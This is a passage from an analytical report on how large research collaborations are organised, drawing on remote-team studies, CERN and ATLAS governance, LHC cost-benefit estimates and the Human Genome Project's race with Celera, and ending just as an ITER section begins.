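*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) uses the disruption index to compare teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more. It covers 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. A paper counts as disruptive if its index is above zero.

The share of disruptive papers fell from 28% to 22% as the distance between team members rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres. For patents, it fell from 67% to 55%. Among distant teams, 24% of papers by teams within one time zone were disruptive, compared with 22% for teams that spanned several.

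Most of this gap reflects other differences between the teams. After the researchers adjusted for field, period, team size, career age, author identity and other factors, the figures were 20.4% for local teams and 19.5% for remote ones. A difference of less than one percentage point is a weak reason to avoid a distant partner with rare skills.

The criticism of the disruption index only partly applies to this result. Because the team looked only at whether the index was positive or negative, N_R has no effect. In the earlier example, the longer reference list cut the score from 0.05 to 0.005, but the paper would still count as disruptive because the score stayed positive. However, the list also moved papers from N_F to N_B. If it had moved one more, N_F would have been 7 and N_B 8, and the paper would have become "developing". Petersen and colleagues make this objection to the remote-team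 study and add that it did not account for the number of references. Distant teams tend to be larger, and larger teams tend to write longer reference lists, so part of the remaining gap could be an artefact.

Two other findings do not depend on the index. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they defined breakthroughs as papers that introduced new scientific concepts, or patents that introduced new technology codes. They also used the contribution statements of 89,575 papers in four journals to analyse what each author had done. The table compares the same scientists in local and remote teams.

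| Task | Share taking part in local teams | Share taking part in remote teams |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

The drop was largest for conceiving the research. Lin and colleagues explain that a half-formed idea is hard to discuss at a distance, whereas a well-defined experiment is easy to hand over. The drop was larger when one author was much more senior than the other. In local teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together hardly depended on how often each had been cited. In remote teams, it fell from 33% when the two had similar citation counts to 23% when one had about ten thousand times as many citations as the other.

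Selection could also explain some of this. A scientist may join a distant team because it needs a particular measurement, after its leaders have settled the idea. The statements are also self-reported and come from only four prominent journals. Still, they describe the division of work directly, which makes them more useful to the designers of a shared programme than a small change in a disputed index. They suggest bringing people together while they choose the question and the method, and letting them carry out the work from home. The benefit may be modest, since in the surveys of American university projects, meeting in person only slightly reduced the disadvantage of working across institutions.

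### Nationality and leadership

Distance is an imperfect guide to the effect of national borders. Paris and Frankfurt are in different countries but less than 600 kilometres apart, much closer than New York and San Francisco, which are in the same country. *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on nationality itself, from 273,109 papers that used 76 large research facilities, such as the powerful X-ray sources that many laboratories share.

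The study measured novelty, which differs from disruption, by comparing how often pairs of journals appear in the same reference list with how often they would by chance. A paper counts as novel if its list includes sufficiently unusual pairs. It can therefore be novel before anyone has cited it, but an unusual combination need not be useful.

Papers with authors from more than one country were slightly less likely to be novel, a difference of roughly one percentage point at the sample's average novelty rate of about 36%. Yet papers whose outside leaders came mostly from the facility's own country were also slightly less novel than those led mainly from abroad. Both results come from a model that accounts for team size, field and the leaders' reputations, and Zhang and colleagues included nationality only as a background factor. The results give no reason to expect a large creative gain or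 loss from mixing nationalities.

Citation counts and measures of output may favour international work more than measures of novelty do. Frota and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues which found that international collaboration in particular was associated with later increases in a scientist's output. That is compatible with international work being slightly less novel, because a scientist can write more papers with foreign partners without drawing on more unusual sources.

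In the facility study, Zhang and colleagues mainly examined how outside users work with the scientists employed there. Users bring a research question, and staff know what the equipment can do. The researchers estimated that 35.8% of papers by outside users alone would be novel, compared with 35.9% when staff had supporting roles and 37.9% when staff shared the leadership. In a second analysis, which matched similar papers, they estimated the advantage of shared leadership at 1.8 percentage points and found no clear benefit from a supporting role. Novelty was highest when neither group heavily outnumbered the other.

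First-time users benefited from having staff on the team even in a supporting role, while experienced users benefited only if staff helped to lead. This would make sense if newcomers mainly need someone to explain the equipment, while regular users already know how to run it but could still use help choosing what to try. A shared AI laboratory would similarly have to decide whether its engineers only run experiments for visiting researchers or also help design them.

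These differences are small, and a machine-learning model inferred who led each team from details such as author order and the authors' earlier publications. The model made a fair number of errors. Staff may also agree to lead only projects they find original, which would produce the same pattern even if their leadership had no effect.

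## CERN and the ATLAS experiment

CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), sends beams of protons around a 27-kilometre tunnel and makes them collide. Detectors the size of buildings record the particles that fly out. In 2012 the teams that run the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had predicted in 1964. Each team has several thousand members, whereas the American studies of research projects mostly covered groups of about five people.

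States own the CERN laboratory and pay for the accelerator under a treaty, while universities and research institutes design, build and run the detectors under much looser agreements. CERN's own researchers take part in the detector teams, but CERN does not command those teams.

### What the member states agreed

The accelerator is the main resource that the states pool. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016), in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider*, calculated that CERN spent about €5.2 billion on it from 1993 to 2013. They put the expected cost of the whole project up to 2025, including the detectors but not the scientists' pay, at €13.5 billion, or roughly €400 million a year over 33 years. A large country could afford this, but few would want to spend it alone on a machine with no commercial use.

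CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which the members amended in 1971, sets out how they share the costs. Each state pays in proportion to its average national income over the three latest years with available figures. The CERN Council, on which all members sit, can cap any state's share and reduce the contributions of poorer members. States that join later also pay towards equipment that the others have already bought.

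A state that pays more does not get more votes. Each has one, and the majority required depends on the decision.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | More than half of the states voting |
| Budget | Two-thirds of the states voting |
| A new research programme, or the choice of a director-general | Two-thirds of all member states |
| Admission of a new member state | All member states |

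Two other rules protect paying states: members contribute only to the programmes they join and usually vote only on those, and a state that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government.

Article II bars CERN from military work and requires that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". This duty applies to what CERN produces, while Article III lets a member state withhold any of its own information if it believes that sharing it would harm its security. CERN's founders chose a field in which the laboratory could do without states' secrets, and they did not require states to share them.

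### How ATLAS makes decisions

ATLAS began in 1992, when CERN pressed several groups with rival detector plans to merge and save money. Two of them, EAGLE and ASCOT, formed ATLAS. *Justification and Interlaced Knowledge at ATLAS, CERN* (Tuertscher, Garud and Kumaraswamy, 2014) uses 20 years of archives and 108 interviews to study how the collaboration chose a design. By its count, nearly 3,000 experts from 175 institutes in 38 countries worked on the detector over 18 years.

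An institute joins ATLAS by signing a legally unenforceable memorandum of understanding. It brings its own staff and money from its national funding agency, and it often contributes partly in kind by building a piece of the detector and shipping it to Geneva. The members elect a spokesperson, who represents ATLAS and can arbitrate if asked but has no formal authority over people employed elsewhere. A collaboration board makes final decisions by a two-thirds majority, with one vote per institute regardless of size. Its votes usually confirm what the members have already agreed in open meetings.

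These rules separate design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to study and how, and the ATLAS institutes share it. Infrastructure authority is control over the money and equipment the work depends on. CERN controls the accelerator, and the national agencies control much of the detector's budget.

The 175 institutes in ATLAS form 15,225 possible pairs to keep aligned. ATLAS made this easier by dividing the detector into subsystems, each with its own community of specialists. But the designs for these subsystems depended on technologies that did not yet exist, and ATLAS had several candidates for each, so it set up review panels to choose between them. A panel included advocates of the competing designs, neutral members from other parts of ATLAS and sometimes outside scientists. The advocates circulated their evidence beforehand, put written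 questions to their rivals and received answers at the next meeting. Anyone in ATLAS could read the documents and object.

The panel for the calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles, found that the rival groups had based their simulations on different assumptions. It could not compare the results fairly, so it postponed its recommendation until it had data from prototypes. Several panels took one to two years to reach a recommendation. One senior scientist told Tuertscher and colleagues that the process was scientifically very valuable but also very costly.

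### The dispute over the muon detector

Muons are heavier relatives of the electron that pass through most of the detector, so ATLAS needed an outer layer to track them. In 1993 the panel reviewing designs for this layer listened to presentations but asked few questions. If someone raised a point again, the panel referred them to the minutes of an earlier meeting. The spokesperson could not order the panel to change, but warned that the rest of ATLAS had a right to follow the discussion.

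The panel then recommended one technology with little explanation, and the losing groups revolted. One person complained formally about the lack of justification. Another wrote that after years of work the losing groups deserved at least a line on the flaws of their designs. When others in ATLAS looked more closely, they found the recommended technology was slightly better on paper, but the panel had overlooked serious risks in manufacturing and installing it. Scientists working on the rival designs had known about these risks and tried to deal with them.

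The panel's first recommendation was rejected because of the protest. ATLAS held further workshops, the panel examined the competing designs more thoroughly, and its eventual recommendation was acceptable to all the groups. The losing groups had considerable leverage, since they could have left and taken their staff, knowledge and money with them. But their objections also improved the decision, and that improvement would have been less likely if a manager had imposed the panel's first choice.

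Tuertscher and colleagues suggest that the early lack of scrutiny had lasting effects. Unexpected technical problems delayed 14% of design tasks for the muon detector, compared with 9% for the calorimeter. The average delay was 6.7 months for muon tasks and 2.7 months for calorimeter tasks.

This is suggestive, but it compares only two subsystems, and the muon detector may simply have been harder to build. The records of delays also start in 1997, several years after the revolt. By then, the muon specialists had begun to justify their choices about as much as the calorimeter specialists did. The researchers measured justification by looking for words such as "because" and "therefore" in 2,419 ATLAS documents, but these words can introduce bad reasons as well as good ones.

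### One change leads to another

In late 1994 ATLAS agreed on provisional specifications for how the subsystems would fit together, so that the groups could work in parallel. The specifications soon had to change. The planned 12-coil magnet turned out to be too expensive and risky, and a working group proposed one with eight coils. Its opening was 9.4 metres wide instead of 10, which left the subsystems inside it with 90% of the space they had expected.

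Some of the innermost detector's electronics no longer fit. ATLAS formed a task force whose members came from all the main subsystems but were told not to act as their representatives. The task force opened gaps between the calorimeter and the muon detector, and the muon group gave up some space. The cables in their new positions then picked up electrical noise, so the task force added shielding. The shielding put extra material in the particles' path, which could disturb the calorimeter.

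The groups therefore still had to talk to each other after agreeing on an interface. They could solve these problems partly because the long reviews had taught many of them how the other subsystems worked. ATLAS avoided, at great expense, the weak coordination that Cummings and Kiesler found in multi-university projects. However, it is a single successful project, and studying it cannot show whether the detector would have been built sooner under stronger central management.

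### Thousands of authors

ATLAS also writes its papers collectively. A small team carries out an analysis, appointed internal reviewers question it, and a draft then goes to the whole collaboration for comment. The published paper lists the qualified members alphabetically as authors, including people who built or operated the detector but did not work on that analysis. Newcomers qualify by doing technical work for the collaboration.

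Listing 3,000 authors on a paper credits the people who made the data possible, but it makes the usual measures of productivity nearly useless, because neither full nor fractional counting shows much about what an individual did. Internal review also takes time, though it brings many more specialists to a paper than a journal could.

### Why two teams looked for the same particle

ATLAS and CMS use different detector designs and analysed data from different collisions. They kept their analyses apart until the announcement on 4 July 2012, so that neither could adjust its work to match the other's. In the papers that followed, ATLAS put the particle's mass at 126.0 gigaelectronvolts and CMS at 125.3, each with an uncertainty of about 0.6. A proton's mass is about 0.94 gigaelectronvolts.

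Each signal also reached "five sigma", the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics. If there were no new particle, chance would produce a signal at least this strong only about once in 3.5 million attempts. But this figure does not cover mistakes, such as a badly calibrated instrument. Suppose each team had a 1 in 20 chance of making a mistake that creates a false signal. If their mistakes were unrelated, the chance of both teams making one would be 1 in 400, and the two false signals would also have to appear at the same mass. The real teams were not fully independent, since they used the same beams and relied on the same theory, so an error in the beams or the theory could have misled both.

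This check required a second giant detector and several thousand more scientists. Tuertscher and colleagues give a notional cost of one billion dollars for ATLAS alone, but the teams shared the accelerator, which cost several times as much.

Keeping the data separate was also less efficient. The statistical strength of a signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, so two equal experiments that had each reached about 3.5 sigma could together have reached five. Each needed roughly twice as much data to reach five sigma alone. The teams could still combine their data afterwards, and in 2015 they published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors.

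### What the collider was worth

Florio and colleagues tried to calculate whether the LHC's benefits to society exceed its costs. They discounted most amounts by 3% a year, so that a benefit of €100 ten years in the future counts as about €74 today. They estimated the total benefits at €16.4 billion.

| Benefit | Value in € billion | How the study estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Training of young researchers | 5.5 | Pay about 11.8% higher over a 40-year career |
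| New technology and free software | 5.3 | Extra profits for suppliers and savings for software users |
| Value of knowledge for its own sake | 3.2 | What students said they would pay |
| Visits, websites and news coverage | 2.1 | Mainly the time and travel costs of the public |
| Later papers by outside scientists | 0.3 | Mainly the cost of the time needed to write them |

Florio and colleagues estimated an expected net benefit of €2.9 billion after subtracting costs of €13.5 billion. They varied 19 uncertain quantities at random in 10,000 simulations and found about a 90% chance that the benefits exceed the costs. This percentage reflects only the uncertainty in those quantities, not the possibility that the method itself is wrong.

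Two of the estimates are each about as large as the entire net benefit. One is the value of knowledge for its own sake, without which costs slightly exceed benefits. To estimate it, the team asked 1,027 students in Italy, Spain, France and the United Kingdom what they would pay each year for 30 years, with €2 as the highest option. They applied the positive answers to 73% of graduates in CERN's member states, added 21% for other countries, and assumed that people without a degree would pay nothing. This last assumption is cautious, but people may agree in a questionnaire to payments they would not actually make.

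The other estimate, of about €2.8 billion, is for GEANT4, a free program that simulates how particles pass through matter. Florio and colleagues assumed that each research centre or firm that uses the program but did not help to develop it saved the full development cost, about €35 million up to 2013. Some of them might instead have shared the cost of an alternative or done without one.

The figure for the largest benefit, training, also depends on people's own estimates. The team asked current and former LHC students how much the experience had added or would add to their pay. The team had no comparison group of similar physicists who had trained elsewhere, so it could not check the answers against actual differences in pay.

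Some of the omissions lower the estimated net benefit. The analysis gives no value to any future use of the Higgs boson or other discoveries. Forte said in Symmetry's *The value of basic research* that the main goal "is priceless and therefore has no price attached". The net benefit remained positive when the team attributed as much as 75% of CERN's overheads to the LHC.

Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, argued in *Some remarks concerning the cost/benefit analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2016) that the LHC poses "serious difficulties" for cost-benefit analysis, partly because of the special character of scientific projects. Another criticism is that Florio and colleagues left out the costs of a major accident and of eventually dismantling the machine. *La Cost-Benefit Analysis delle grandi infrastrutture*, an Italian re-examination of their work, sets out to add uncertainty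 and the risk of accidents.

Florio and Giffoni (2022) later analysed an upgrade to the collider and found a 94% chance of a net benefit. This is not independent confirmation, because Florio worked on both studies. CERN cites such results to argue for its next collider.

None of this shows whether the collaborations do science efficiently. Florio and colleagues assumed that the papers written by LHC scientists were worth what the scientists' time cost, and left both amounts out of the calculation. If ATLAS had needed twice as many physicists to write the same papers, the calculated net benefit would have been the same. The analysis also compares the LHC with "business as usual" (University of Milan teaching slides, *Application of the model*, 2023), not with another way of organising the research.

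We cannot make that second comparison because no single institution has built and run a similar collider alone. The United States began a larger one in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993, before it produced any collisions. Comparing ATLAS with CMS would not help either, since both are large international collaborations.

### Limits on openness

CERN has a duty to publish its results, but outsiders do not get the data immediately. Under a 2020 policy, the main LHC experiments begin to release data suitable for research about five years after collecting them, and aim to release the full set by the time the experiment closes. Raw data are also hard to use without the software and a detailed knowledge of the detector. The delay in release gives the people who built the instrument the first chance to make discoveries with it, which helps to explain why institutes commit years of work. But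 outsiders also cannot check a new result against the underlying data for several years, and until then the main check comes from the other experiment.

CERN also limits who may take part. Russia was never a member state, but it had observer status and a cooperation agreement. The Council suspended Russia's observer status after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*. In December 2023 the Council decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire. CERN set the end of cooperation for 27 June 2024 with Belarus and 30 November 2024 with Russia. Scientists from Russian institutes who had held CERN passes since the spring and summer of 2022 could work there until the November date, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), but CERN issued no new passes.

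A CERN spokesman said in September 2024 that the decision affected fewer than 500 scientists, less than 3% of a community of about 17,000, Dawn reported. According to The Moscow Times (2024), he estimated that around 90 others had moved to institutes elsewhere and could continue, because the ban applied to employers, not nationality. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* puts the number of scientists from institutes in Russia before the invasion at about 1,000. We cannot take the difference between 1,000 and 500 as the number who left, because the earlier figure includes several hundred people from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, near Moscow.

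JINR is an international organisation with its own agreement with CERN. The Council decided not to end that agreement but kept the restrictions it had imposed in March 2022, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*. When the Council considered the agreement in June 2022, it needed only a simple majority of the states voting, as CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records. Approving a new accelerator takes two-thirds of all members. Researchers at CERN had mixed opinions, and some hoped that science could keep peaceful contacts open. The choice was political, since the research had not become any more secret or dangerous.

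### Why the collaboration held together

An institute could leave ATLAS at any time, but no accelerator other than the LHC produced collisions at such high energies. This probably did more than the memorandum to keep members in the collaboration. A programme whose members can each do similar work at home would have more trouble keeping them, and might need stronger contracts or some other benefit that members lose when they leave.

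The members also largely agreed on what they wanted to find out. EAGLE and ASCOT had different designs but similar scientific goals, so they could use simulations and prototypes to test which design served those goals better. Such tests would not have settled a disagreement about what the detector should measure.

Publication was easier to accept because the Higgs boson had no commercial or military use. CERN almost never patents its inventions, and its suppliers could profit from what they learned without stopping physicists from publishing. The same publication rule would be much harder to keep at a laboratory whose results were valuable to companies or armies.

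ATLAS also drew on experience, taking much of its form of government from earlier experiments at CERN, two of which had led to a Nobel Prize in 1984. A new programme could copy the voting rules, but its members might have to learn how to argue about a design without anyone in charge.

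## The Human Genome Project and its private competitor

Unlike the Large Hadron Collider, the Human Genome Project had a competitor. The project was run by an international consortium from 1990 to 2003, and governments and a British charity paid for most of it. In 1998 Celera Genomics, a new American company led by the biologist Craig Venter, set out to sequence the genome in three years. Both published drafts in the same week of February 2001, but Celera had also used the consortium's data, which makes the result of the race much harder to interpret.

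### Two ways to read a genome

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, of four kinds. Machines in the 1990s could read only about 500 bases at a time, so both sides broke DNA into random fragments, read them, and used computers to join fragments whose ends matched. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (2024) compares this to a jigsaw puzzle.

Because the fragments are random, researchers have to read far more DNA than the genome contains. If they read each base *c* times on average, the chance of missing any particular base is about e^(−*c*). That is 13.5% with twofold coverage and 0.7% with fivefold coverage. 0.7% of the genome is about 20 million bases, spread across many gaps. Human DNA also contains repeats, long stretches that occur almost identically in many places, so a computer can easily join two fragments that belong on different chromosomes.

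The public project dealt with repeats by working clone by clone. Its scientists first cut the genome into overlapping pieces of about 170,000 bases, copied each piece in bacteria to make a "clone", and mapped where the clones belonged. They then broke up each clone, read the fragments and reassembled them. Repeats elsewhere in the genome could not disrupt the assembly, because the computer handled one clone at a time. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who all led large centres in the public project, put the cost of making and mapping the clones at roughly a tenth of the total or less in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002).

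Celera skipped the map and used a whole-genome shotgun method, in which it broke up the entire genome at once and made 27 million reads. It read both ends of pieces about 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 bases long, so the distance between the reads in each pair was known. These distances helped the computer bridge gaps and repeats. The computer first built unbroken stretches of sequence, called contigs, and then used the pairs to link contigs into longer chains, called scaffolds. The scaffolds still had to be placed on the chromosomes.

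The clone-by-clone method is much easier to divide among laboratories. A centre can take one region of a chromosome and finish it without waiting for anyone else's results. With the shotgun method, many laboratories can produce reads, but assembly requires all the reads at once because any read might overlap with any other. The shotgun method therefore suits an organisation with one large computing centre and one team of programmers.

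### How the consortium organised the work

Twenty centres in China, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States produced the public sequence. The main funders were the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US Department of Energy and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003) is an account by the officials who managed the project for these three funders. No central authority controlled all the money, but each funder had power over the centres it paid. NIH used competitive review to expand its best centres and phase out those that produced too little or cost too much.

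When the centres' leaders met in Houston in February 1999, nine months after Celera was formed, the centres had sequenced less than 15% of the genome. Francis Collins of NIH proposed covering 90% in draft form by the spring of 2000, about 18 months ahead of the existing plan. *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* (Collins, 2001) gives the calculation behind this. The five largest centres might make 36 million reads a year, each of 500 bases, and three-quarters would be usable. That comes to 13.5 billion bases, enough to cover the genome 4.5 times.

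Some centres would have to increase production tenfold within months, although attempts to do more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed. After a day of argument, the directors of the five centres agreed. Four were American and the fifth was the Sanger Centre in England, and Collins expected the five to do 80–85% of the work. The centres began holding conference calls every Friday and had their output and quality reviewed monthly. Clone selection, which had been regional, became centralised.

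The smaller centres stayed in the project, and at meetings in May and September 1999 the full group divided up the genome so that every region was assigned to a centre and few were sequenced twice. New machines worked badly at first, and by September production was well behind schedule. By January 2000 the centres were together reading 1,000 bases a second, fast enough to read the genome's length once in about five weeks.

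It is uncertain how much of the acceleration was due to Celera. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, notes that many observers credit the company's arrival. Collins accepts that competition was an extra incentive, but says that most of the technical advances came from the project's own earlier work. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but leaders of several large centres had been calling for a faster programme since the mid-1990s, and NIH was already about to increase funding for its three largest centres when the Houston meeting took place.

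### Did Celera produce its own genome?

The two drafts of February 2001 contained similar amounts of sequence. Waterston and colleagues calculated that the public draft contained 92% of the gene-rich part of the genome and that Celera's two versions contained 89% and 91%. But both of Celera's versions combined its own data, which covered the genome 5.1 times, with data that the public project had posted online. Celera had not published an assembly of its own data alone.

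Waterston and colleagues argued that the way Celera added the public data preserved much of the public project's assembly. Celera cut the public sequence into artificial reads of 550 bases, each overlapping the next by half. These reads left no gaps within any stretch of public sequence, whereas real reads fall at random and leave gaps. To show the effect, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way and reassembled it. Half of the result lay in contigs of at least 421,000 bases. With random reads at fivefold coverage, the figure was 11,000.

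They also pointed out that Celera relied on public maps to place its scaffolds on the chromosomes. For its second version, Celera sorted its reads by public clone before assembling them, which was close to the public project's method. Celera used this version for all the biological analysis in its paper.

Myers, Sutton and colleagues (2002), in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, replied for Celera that chromosome 22 was a misleading test because it makes up only about 1% of the genome and its sequence was already finished. Most of the public data consisted of short, unordered and sometimes faulty pieces, so Celera's program had to accept overlaps that matched only 94%. Myers and colleagues repeated the experiment under increasingly realistic conditions.

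| Public data cut up and reassembled | Match required | Half of the sequence in contigs of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22 alone | 100% | 2,488,500 bases |
| Chromosome 22 alone | 94% | 256,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22, mixed with the rest of the genome | 94% | 20,400 bases |
| All the public data | 94% | 6,800 bases |

In the last test, the program assembled the public data into about 2.1 million contigs, although the data had been in only 677,708 pieces before Celera cut them up. The program therefore did not simply restore the original pieces. Myers and colleagues attributed the long-range order in Celera's drafts to the company's own paired reads. Half of Celera's sequence was in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million bases, compared with 0.27 million for the public draft.

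This is a good answer to the claim that the artificial reads preserved the public assembly, but it does not make Celera's drafts independent. Myers and colleagues concede that neither version was a completely "pure" application of the shotgun method. A year later, Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2003) repeated in *More on the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had reported only joint assemblies. In *The independence of our genome assemblies*, Adams, Sutton and colleagues (2003) rejected their analysis as incorrect.

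Better evidence came from Istrail, Sutton and colleagues (2004), in *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. They described an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 from its own reads, with some help from public data on the ends of 104,000 clones. The public sequence was nearly complete by 2004, so they could judge all the earlier assemblies against it.

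| Assembly | Source of data | Bases matching the later public sequence | Share of these in one consistent order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, December 2000 | Public | 2.50 billion | 73% |
| Celera's first version, November 2000 | Both | 2.50 billion | 80% |
| Celera's second version, January 2001 | Both | 2.52 billion | 79% |
| Celera, December 2001 | Celera, plus public clone ends | 2.66 billion | 96% |
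| Public, December 2001 | Public | 2.65 billion | 77% |

The result is strong evidence that the shotgun method could produce a good draft, although several members of this team had led Celera's effort and the public sequence captured long repeats better. It does not show what Celera could have published alone in February 2001, because Celera's programmers improved their software after that paper.

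### Which side was more productive?

John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre, wrote in *The Common Thread* (2002) that Celera claimed to have sequenced the genome "faster, more cheaply and more completely" than the public project. This is a rival's summary, but each part of the claim has had defenders.

Celera began sequencing in 1999 and had a draft by 2001. The public project had started in 1990, but it spent its early years on maps and better technology, and Celera then used the maps. Celera also read less DNA than Venter had first planned. His forecast of a nearly complete genome assumed tenfold coverage, about twice what Celera produced. The free public data presumably made it easier to stop early.

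The $3 billion often quoted for the public project, against about $300 million for Celera, comes from a 1988 plan to spend $200 million a year for 15 years. Collins and colleagues say that the project cost less than expected. The public project also covered much more than human sequencing, including genetic maps, new technology and the genomes of yeast, a worm and a fruit fly. Research on ethical, legal and social questions received 3–5% of the budget.

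By November 2002 the public centres could produce finished sequence for about 9 cents a base. At that price, 3 billion bases would cost about $270 million, less than a tenth of the planned budget. A large part of the public money had therefore gone into other goals and into making sequencing cheap. Any organisation that started later would have looked efficient compared with one that had paid for the earlier work.

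Celera stopped sequencing the human genome after its 2001 draft. The public centres continued, closing gaps and correcting errors, and in April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule, they announced that they had finished about 98% of the gene-containing part to an accuracy of 99.99%. The public sequence of October 2003 had 512 contigs (unbroken stretches of sequence), while Celera's assembly of December 2001 had 211,493.

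We therefore cannot calculate a fair ratio of output to cost for the two sides. The race shows that one company could turn public maps, public data and its own reads into a competitive draft in about two years. It also suggests that a consortium can move quickly when a few strong members do most of the work. We cannot estimate from it what Celera would have spent without the consortium, or when the consortium would have finished without Celera.

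### Publishing within a day

Celera could use the public data because of the Bermuda Principles, which the centres' leaders agreed on in Bermuda in 1996. These required each centre to post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 to 2,000 bases on a public database within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. *The Bermuda Triangle* (2018), a history of the agreement, traces it to a proposal that Sulston and Waterston made in late 1995, based on their practice when sequencing the worm. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, by comparison, wait about five years before they start releasing research data.

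Immediate release of the data let outside scientists start looking for disease genes before the project was complete. One scholar whom Williams cites argues that it was also meant to discourage patents on genes. But the centres gave up the advantage of seeing their own data first, and they supplied it free to their competitor, Celera. Waterston and colleagues wrote that "When speed truly matters, openness is the answer," and took Celera's use of the data as proof that the policy worked.

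Celera planned to release data every three months and to sell access to its databases. When the public side objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (2023). Collins and colleagues say that data release divided the two sides more than technology did. Several attempts to merge the efforts failed, and the teams agreed only to announce and publish their drafts together.

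Williams used the split to measure the effect of restrictions on data. From 2001 to 2003, anyone could look at Celera's draft, but companies had to pay substantial fees for the data and negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. The restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had also sequenced it. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 had been under Celera's control for up to two years. Williams compared them with other genes first sequenced in the same year.

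| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications on links to traits or diseases | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3% | 5.4% |

These gaps could exist because the genes that the public centres had not yet reached were less interesting. Williams therefore also examined whether research on the same gene increased after the restrictions ended, and whether genes Celera held for longer fared worse than those it held briefly. Among Celera's genes, signs of a gene's likely value did not predict when the public project would reach it, which makes the second comparison fairly convincing. She estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

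That is a large effect for restrictions that lasted two years at most and that everyone knew would end. But if Celera's arrival led to earlier sequencing of the entire genome, that gain could outweigh the loss on 6% of the genes. Williams suggests that a government could have kept any such gain and avoided the loss by paying Celera to release its data. Her measures also miss some work, because listing in the directory of diagnostic tests was voluntary. And the restrictions she studied were meant to earn money, whereas AI safety findings might be restricted because they could be dangerous to publish.

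### The $140 return

In his 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama said that every dollar invested in mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the American economy. The figure came from a 2011 report that Battelle, an American research organisation, produced with funding from the foundation of a company that sold sequencing equipment. Battelle added up the economic output of the American genomics industry, the business it brought to suppliers and the money its workers spent, then compared the total with federal spending on the project.

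Output is a poor measure of benefit. If a firm spends $1 million on salaries and equipment for a drug that fails, the spending still counts as output, although many of the same people and materials would have been useful elsewhere. The calculation also credits the project with an industry that needed a great deal of private investment and would have existed in some form anyway. The study of the Large Hadron Collider by Florio and colleagues relied on doubtful assumptions, but it did subtract costs from benefits.

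As with the collider, even a sound estimate of the benefits would not show that a consortium was the best way to obtain them. Celera was about to produce a draft anyway. The public project added a finished sequence that everyone could use without a licence, but the $140 figure does not isolate the value of that addition.

### Why the work could be divided

The centres did not have to agree on what to look for, because the order of the bases in a clone is the same whoever reads it. The planners had also defined in advance how much of the genome to finish and how accurately, leaving out the parts that were too hard for the technology of the time. Nurk, Koren and colleagues published *The complete sequence of a human genome* only in 2022.

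Common standards then made the pieces interchangeable, and the centres could check each piece separately. In one exercise, two other centres checked a random sample of each centre's files. Eight scientists took responsibility for whole chromosomes, and managers could see from the reports whether each of about 27,000 joins between clones was justified. NIH's project managers tracked every centre's output weekly and could reassign a region if its owner fell behind, though they never had to. A badly sequenced clone could mostly be fixed without changing the clones around it, whereas at ATLAS a narrower magnet had forced changes in one subsystem after another.

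Joining the pieces into a draft, however, did not split neatly among centres, because the assembly program had to reconcile 13 kinds of data. David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Jane Gitschier in *Life, the Universe, and Everything* (2013) that the consortium had two groups working on the assembly in 2000 and neither was succeeding. He said his own group had no funding or mandate for the task. One of its members, Jim Kent, wrote the program anyway, coding so hard that he had to ice his wrists.

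## ITER and the Human Brain Project

ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members build parts that have to fit together to within millimetres, unlike the Human Genome Project's pieces of DNA. ITER is many years late, and in 2013 outside reviewers sharply criticised its management because nobody had enough authority over the members. In 2015 a mediation committee criticised the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme of the European Union, because a few scientists had too much authority.

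### How ITER's members divide the work

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as happens in the sun. ITER will heat hydrogen until its nuclei fuse, and use magnets to hold the hot gas inside a ring-shaped steel chamber. The goal is 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for at least 400 seconds at a time. ITER will not generate electricity, but reaching this goal would make fusion power stations more plausible.

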